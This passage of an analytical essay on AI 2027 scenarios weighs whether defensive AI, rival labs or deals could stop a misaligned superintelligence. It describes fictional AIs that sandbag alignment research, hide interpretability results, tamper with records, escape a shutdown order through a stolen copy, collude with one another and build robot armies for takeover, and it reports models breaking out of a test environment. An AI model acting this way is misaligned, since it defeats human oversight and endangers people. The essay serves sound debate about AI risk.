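AI 2027 contains support for both Kokotajlo and Buterin. Agent-4 sandbags only on the small fraction of alignment research that might solve the problem or expose its scheming, which is the selective sabotage Kokotajlo had in mind. It does most other work properly, because staff would notice if it stopped being useful. But Agent-3 catches it. When researchers add random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies do better on some alignment tasks, as if Agent-4 had been deliberately doing them badly. Detection largely works in the story,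 and the committee would have reversed its decision to carry on if two members had changed their votes.

Davidson's test can also fail, because comparing lists reveals only which projects a list leaves out. An AI could name all 50 projects and do poor work on the one that matters. To catch that, staff would have to know how quickly a superintelligence should be able to invent, say, a universal virus detector, and they would have nothing to compare its progress with.

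An earlier, more trustworthy AI would help with defences. Davidson's example used Agent-1, and AI 2027 describes Agent-2 as mostly aligned. OpenBrain is training Agent-2 in January 2027 and has Agent-4 by September, so its staff have about eight months to get fairly honest help. Starting early is more useful if the real interval is longer.

Eli Lifland, one of Kokotajlo's co-authors, said the AIs would also have to hide what they learned about reading neural networks. He thought it mattered more whether humans could learn to evaluate alignment in 2028 than whether they could build an aligned human-level AI. In the story, Agent-4 learns to read its own neural network well enough to redesign itself as Agent-5. Humans with the same knowledge might be able to see its goals, so it tells them the research is too complicated to explain. Lifland expected that a superintelligence could keep this secret,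 but thought that keeping it for long might seriously constrain an AI only somewhat better than humans.

Defences may also be missing simply because nobody builds them. Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had built protective AI ahead of harms such as AI-induced psychosis. He had not yet read Buterin's essay, and was addressing anyone who hopes that gradual progress will keep defensive AI ahead. If he is right, the AIs have little to sabotage, because few people ask for the defences.

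The executive order on advanced AI that President Trump issued in June 2026 is a partial counterexample to Kokotajlo's argument. According to Scientific American, it asks companies to work with the government to choose "trusted partners" who get new models early, partly to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The government is thus trying to use AI for defence before attackers have the same models. But the scheme is voluntary, and it gives defenders the same models that Kokotajlo thinks they may need protection from.

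### France against the robots

Kokotajlo's remaining argument would apply even if every defence worked as intended. Even if its networks could withstand superintelligent hacking, he wrote, France would still have to beat Consensus-1's military, which by then would be a huge force of robots and drones from the world's two largest economies.

The story gives some idea of the scale. By the end of 2028, according to the AI Futures Project, the new factory zones are producing a million robots a month, in an economy that doubles in a year or less. If monthly output also doubles each year, the number of robots they add in the 18 months to mid-2030, in millions, is:

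12 ÷ ln 2 × (2^1.5 − 1) ≈ 32

France has fewer than 70 million people. Most of those robots would be working in factories, since most of the capacity goes into building more capacity, but the AI could presumably put many of them to other uses. Distance would not protect France much either, because by late 2029 there are zones all around the world, and some could be in France.

France is an odd example because it has nuclear weapons, and Kokotajlo does not mention them. In the scenario, both superpowers have new missile interceptors by 2029, which might stop a French strike. If they did not, France would probably still lose, but Consensus-1 would suffer greater losses.

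Finnveden pointed out that Buterin's first precondition, local control of physical security, was meant to deal with this problem. If different authorities run their own forces, there may be no single military under Consensus-1, even inside the United States. But Finnveden doubted that AI-run American police forces could match the national military. He thought it more promising to divide the military so that AIs from different companies run different units. He found it plausible that the government would want several suppliers anyway.

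Kokotajlo agreed that the United States could build up its forces in a way that would survive all of OpenBrain's AIs turning out to be misaligned. He gave three reasons why it would not:

- It would cost a lot and slow the country down in the race against China.
- The government decided in late 2027 that OpenBrain's AIs were aligned, and everything it has seen since has seemed to confirm that.
- OpenBrain's AIs are superhuman at politics and persuasion, and they would steer the decision.

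Of the three reasons, only the cost would deter a government that distrusted OpenBrain. The other two apply once officials trust the company's AIs and take their advice. Even the cost depends on the rivalry with China. That rivalry formally ends with the 2029 deal, but by then both armies exist and the same AI runs them.

Finnveden's guess about suppliers looks reasonable so far. Axios reported in 2026 that US national security agencies had 120 days to update their procurement so they could quickly adopt the most advanced models "from multiple vendors". Buying from several companies makes separate forces possible, but the forces won't be separate if every unit can use every model or if one vendor's AI manages the others. Finnveden also saw a deeper problem in that AIs from different companies might all be misaligned and side with one another.

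### What the argument takes for granted

For the sake of argument, Buterin accepted part of the race ending, including that misaligned AIs have won their makers' trust and moved into both armies. Given this, Kokotajlo's conclusion almost follows, and he needs the merger only to remove the last independent suppliers. But the conclusion is then about the scenario rather than the real world. Someone who gives each of the first three premises an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should put the chance of all three at about 51%. If one of them failed, other things could still go wrong.

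Kokotajlo thinks the real world is heading for misaligned AI. In the July 2026 interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published, he said that under current conditions AIs were more likely than not to turn on us. In November, he said in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) that unless the AI companies slow down substantially, misaligned AIs will probably be in charge within a couple of years. The other guest, Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind, thought such rapid progress much less likely. The two also disagreed about how well the apparent niceness of current AIs predicts how later ones will treat people.

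Trust is the premise people can most easily change, and real developers are not as complacent as OpenBrain's leaders. Fortune (2026) reported in July on a letter in which AI company staff raised concerns about the pace of development. The letter came soon after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a closed test environment. That failure was visible, but Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox's listeners that he worries about hidden ones, in which a capable AI realises it is misaligned and conceals this until it no longer needs to.

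*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), from Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, explores what happens when trust breaks down. The White House concludes that Agent-4 is probably misaligned and orders OpenBrain to shut it down. By then Agent-4 has secretly let Chinese hackers steal a copy of it, and it survives. Kokotajlo commented that he liked this better than the slowdown ending of AI 2027, where Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies". Even so, Agent-4 and its Chinese ally later put their chance of a takeover at only 10%. Distrust is one reason, but OpenBrain also has close competitors in this version and the government is more competent.

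When people stop trusting the AIs matters as much as whether they do. In the original race ending, humans could likely still switch off Agent-5 in December 2027, and the AI Futures Project says that was probably the last month in which people had any plausible chance of keeping control. By late 2029 everyone knows that the AIs could overpower them, and an official who became suspicious then could do very little. Buterin mostly places his wearables and sensors in 2029 and 2030. If Kokotajlo is right about the robots, people would have to build effective defences by 2027, or use the time they had left to stop the AI from acquiring an army.

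## Would rival companies close behind the leader change the outcome?

In the race ending, only the two misaligned AIs are capable enough to supply good defences, but a rival company close behind the leader might be capable enough too. Kokotajlo wrote that he would feel more optimistic if several US companies were within three months of the frontier, even during the intelligence explosion, when AIs take over improving AI and progress speeds up sharply. At least one of those companies would also need an aligned AI.

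Kokotajlo doubted that close rivals would change the outcome. He thought a six-month lead was probably too big, and feared that an aligned AI that far behind a misaligned one would lose. He also expected the "alignment tax", the time or capability a developer gives up to make its AI aligned, to set companies back by more than three months.

A company that starts one month behind the leader, then spends four months on alignment work that the leader skips, gets its aligned AI five months after the leader gets a misaligned one. If Kokotajlo is right about how much time alignment work adds, even a company that was level with the leader would fall outside the three-month limit by making its AI safe. The problem would go away if every company did this work, but few would volunteer in the middle of a race, so getting them all to do it would probably take a law or a treaty.

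### When is six months too long?

In AI 2027, Agent-4 makes OpenBrain's AI research 50 times faster. At that speed, six months of research equals 25 years at the old pace, and even one month equals about four. This makes plausible Kokotajlo's view that the AI in front might come up with an attack that the one behind has never considered.

Tom Davidson replied that a six-month delay "seems fine", because a takeover would take years, as would rolling out broad physical infrastructure. Even an AI with 25 extra years of research would have to wait for its factories to be built.

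A simple timeline shows when each of them is right. Suppose the leader's AI needs *A* months after becoming superintelligent before it can win by force. An aligned AI reaches the same level *L* months later, and then needs *D* months to get defences in place. The defences are ready in time if:

*L* + *D* < *A*

In the race ending, Agent-5 is superintelligent by about the end of 2027 and the attack comes in mid-2030, so *A* is about 30 months. The other values in the table are illustrative.

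| Months until the attack (*A*) | Months to install defences (*D*) | Lag must be under | Is a six-month lag short enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 18 | 12 months | Yes |
| 30 | 27 | 3 months | No |
| 12 | 3 | 9 months | Yes |
| 12 | 9 | 3 months | No |

Going by the story's dates, Davidson is right if the defenders can install their defences in less than two years, but Kokotajlo is right if that takes almost as long as preparing the attack, or if the AI finds a way to win without factories.

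The size of the armies matters too. If two sides start from equal bases and double their output every year, roughly the pace in AI 2027, the side that starts six months late has about 71% of the other's output at any given time, which might be enough to defend itself. If output doubles every two months, the late side has an eighth. A rival American company would also start from a much smaller base than the combined industry of two superpowers.

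The timeline leaves out what the leader does while it waits. Agent-5 can lobby, hack and undercut its rivals from the first day, and Kokotajlo expected power to concentrate in two companies well before any war. Davidson's argument therefore holds only if the second company survives politically and commercially long enough to use its AI, which seems harder to meet than the physical requirement.

Davidson also wrote that if Buterin is right about defence, people should be much happier with a world in which only one lab solves alignment, and more reluctant to merge all the labs into a single project. He thought Kokotajlo supported such a merger, but Kokotajlo did not reply to the comment.

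### Would the AIs side with one another?

Several close rivals don't help much if all their AIs are misaligned. Lukas Finnveden thought that if all superintelligences were misaligned, they would probably be willing and able to coordinate, overthrow humanity and divide the spoils. This is roughly the bargain behind Consensus-1 in AI 2027.

The commenter GideonF was less sure. Suppose there are three misaligned AIs. One might do better by using humanity's resources to defeat the other two, in return for, say, 80% of the reachable universe, than by splitting the universe equally with them. If the three AIs together had a 90% chance of winning, an equal share would be worth an average of 30% of the reachable universe to each. The deal with humanity would be better for any AI that thought it had more than a 37.5% chance of winning that way, since 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.3. An AI could therefore have good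 reason to switch sides even if that made it less likely to win.

Thane Ruthenis answered that unaugmented humans cannot make a real deal with a superintelligence because they cannot enforce it or check that it is genuine. Ruthenis argued that the AI would betray them once they were no longer useful, and that asking it for tools to verify its promises would not help because it would sabotage the tools. Even a mathematical proof could exploit a bug in proof-checking software or a predictable mistake in how people understand the proof.

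This objection is strong against any deal in which humans receive their share later, but weaker when the AI has to deliver first. Davidson suggested that a single misaligned faction could inform on all the others, and humans could act on that information without trusting the informer's future behaviour. They would need evidence they could understand, such as proof that an AI had tried to copy itself out of the company or had known an answer and withheld it. Finnveden doubted that they would get it, because he thought humans would probably be unable to judge which faction was misaligned once AIs passed some level of capability. Davidson granted that a misaligned AI might choose only plans too complicated for another AI to expose, but noted that this would also limit its options.

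The two of them argued at more length about who is better placed to bargain:

- Davidson thought humans had an advantage because they can use legal institutions that they mean to uphold. AIs planning to break the law and seize power have less credible promises to offer, and he compared them to revolutionaries who turn on one another after winning.
- Finnveden answered that the AIs need not rely on promises. They could arrange things so that each still had some bargaining power after the takeover.
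- Davidson pointed out that an AI might not need a large share. If extra resources are worth less and less to it, a modest payment could be enough, and only a few people would have to agree to pay.
- Finnveden accepted this for AIs that are easily satisfied, but his worry was about those that want as much as they can get. A few individuals cannot credibly promise such an AI legal rights or weapons unless a government backs them.

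Finnveden supported offering deals anyway. But even if a credible offer of a large share would prevent a takeover, he thought humans were less than 50% likely to make one. Davidson came to accept that superintelligent AIs would eventually be competent enough to pursue useful deals with one another, while humans might well fail to do so. That seems right, and it also means offers are most useful early, before the AIs are far more capable than the people making them.

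### The gaps in late 2026

AI 2027 depicts one dominant American company. By January 2026 the AI Futures Project saw a few companies "jockeying for the lead", and as of December 2026 the strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

Scores on the Remote Labor Index give a rough idea of how close Anthropic and OpenAI are. The index gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, both out by September, each scored about 21%. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% in November. The two companies were level in early autumn, and about two months later Anthropic had roughly doubled the score. That is consistent with a gap of less than three months, but it also shows how much can change in that time.

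Models that anyone can download are further behind. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that on 3 December the best of them, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, trailed the best public closed models by about three months, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, by about six. In cybersecurity, Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) found a larger gap in October. A city that used a downloadable model to avoid depending on a leading company for its defences would therefore face a lag at the long end of Kokotajlo's range in cybersecurity, where Buterin's argument depends most on defenders keeping up. Kimi is closer overall, but American officials may be reluctant to rely on a Chinese model.

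None of this meets Kokotajlo's condition, because public releases don't show how far ahead a company is internally or whether its models are aligned. In AI 2027, OpenBrain keeps Agent-4 inside the company while its customers use something weaker, and a real company could do the same. A misaligned model that performs at full ability gets the same benchmark score as an aligned one. AI also progresses less in three months now than it would in three months of an intelligence explosion.

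### A flaw found in time

Buterin hoped that developers with good AI would find flaws before release. One test of this came in July 2026 with HAWK, a digital signature method that was a candidate for a US standard meant to resist quantum computers. Experts had reviewed it for two years. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in computing. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com, before anyone had deployed it.

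This is the order of events Buterin wanted, at a price many governments and companies could pay. But it was the company that built the model, not HAWK's designers using an AI of their own, that found the flaw and chose to publish it. An attacker with sole access to an equally capable model could have kept the flaw secret until HAWK was widely used.

HAWK also gives some support to Davidson's point about delays. A standard takes years to approve and install, so defenders whose AI was six months behind might still have found the flaw in time. They would have much less time with software that companies update every week, and finding a flaw early doesn't help with systems people already depend on.

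### Writing the alternative down

Besides challenging Buterin to write his own scenario, Kokotajlo asked Davidson for five pages on how deals with AIs might lead to victory.

AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, published in October 2025, explains that the group keeps asking for scenarios because abstract proposals can hide a missing step or an assumption that someone will ignore their own incentives. The group had found such a gap in its own plan for the US and China to agree to a pause. Much of the technology for checking compliance did not exist, so the group added a crash programme to develop it earlier in the scenario. Kokotajlo had predicted that Buterin would run into a similar gap over who builds the defensive tools.

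Buterin seems never to have written the scenario. A copy of Kokotajlo's post from about three months later shows 53 comments, none of them by Buterin. He has kept writing about AI, and ForkLog's *Buterin Envisions Future Alliance Between AI and Ethereum* (2026) reported on a post from that February about combining AI with Ethereum while protecting human freedom and security. That post is related but does not describe how people survive OpenBrain and DeepCent.

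A LessWrong user called shanzson took up the challenge. In shanzson's version, events follow the race ending until early 2028, when a household robot kills its owner and a military drone swarm hits the wrong target. Regulators step in. A struggling rival of OpenBrain then secretly releases an engineered virus to win back business. In 2029 a new president seizes OpenBrain's models and agrees on a pause with China, which needs American drugs and vaccines, giving humanity at least five more years.

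Critics in the comments found the story implausible from early 2028, objecting that "misaligned" does not mean cartoonishly evil. An AI with its own goals would want its robots and self-driving cars to be safe, because a murder would get it shut down, and it would not start a war until it expected to win. Shanzson replied that hackers might tamper with the robots and that even a superintelligence could make mistakes. Both are possible, but a plan shouldn't depend on the enemy making mistakes in public. The story also does little to test Buterin's defences, since the virus spreads worldwide and people are saved through politics rather than clean air.

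The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that works on emerging technology, published a "d/acc pathway" that is closer to Buterin's own ideas. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote it after interviewing experts and collecting feedback. Buterin contributed, though the institute says contributors do not necessarily endorse the result. In the pathway, local power grids can disconnect from the national one in an emergency, and rich communities can afford better backup than poor ones. One reader objected that batteries are still far too expensive to store several days of power.

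The pathway was meant to show what d/acc might look like in practice, which is a different question from whether d/acc could stop a misaligned superintelligence that already has the government's trust. It was not an answer to Kokotajlo. The announcement describes months of work and does not mention his challenge.

### Two rivals, one month behind

The closest test of Kokotajlo's condition is the AI Futures Project's January 2026 scenario in which Agent-4 survives an order to shut it down. Its author, Steven Veld, gives OpenBrain two American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, each only a month behind. Elaris ends up with an aligned AI called Elara-3.

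Competition first helps by making problems visible. NeuroMorph rushes out a model that removes a safety check from a hospital's medication software, and four patients die. The public and the government become much more alert. NeuroMorph raises the share of its computing power used for safety from 4% to 9%, while OpenBrain stays at 3%, and Elaris uses NeuroMorph's research to align its own model.

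When a memo about Agent-4's misalignment leaks, the president orders Elara-3 and Agent-4 to test each other. Elara-3 is much like the slightly weaker analyst that Buterin wanted to give officials. It correctly concludes that Agent-4 is hostile. But Agent-4 has tampered with its own records and casts suspicion on Elara-3, so human scientists find the results ambiguous. The White House orders the shutdown anyway and later transfers most of OpenBrain's computing power to Elaris. Elara-3's good case and the government's willingness to act under uncertainty are barely enough in this scenario.

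The collusion that Finnveden feared also happens, between the stolen copy of Agent-4 and DeepCent's misaligned AI. Neither can seize power without the other, so they keep their bargain without needing to trust each other. Agent-4 then spreads its weights across the internet and persuades more than a dozen countries to use it.

By December 2027 the two AIs have weapons but think a takeover would probably fail, so they offer Elara-3 a deal. They will leave Earth alone in exchange for three quarters of the rest of the universe. Elara-3 and the White House accept, and the AIs jointly design a version of Consensus-1 to enforce the agreement. Human survival therefore depends on a deal with misaligned AIs. Ruthenis thought unaided humans could not make such a deal, but these humans have an aligned AI to negotiate and help design the enforcer. Most people survive, but humanity permanently loses the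 share of space it gave up.

Kokotajlo found the upheaval and the grand treaty a bit too fast and too optimistic. The scenario supports his view that close rivals with an aligned AI would improve the odds. It gives less support to the idea that close rivals are likely to have an aligned AI, because Veld said he was more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the team and made alignment slightly easier in the story.

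The AI Futures Project had warned against reading too much into such exercises. It compared a scenario to a builder's blueprint, which a client should demand but which is not enough to win the contract. People also tend to think an event is more likely once they have imagined it in detail. Veld's story cannot show how much the two close rivals would have helped on their own, because he also changed several other things, such as how manipulative the AIs are.
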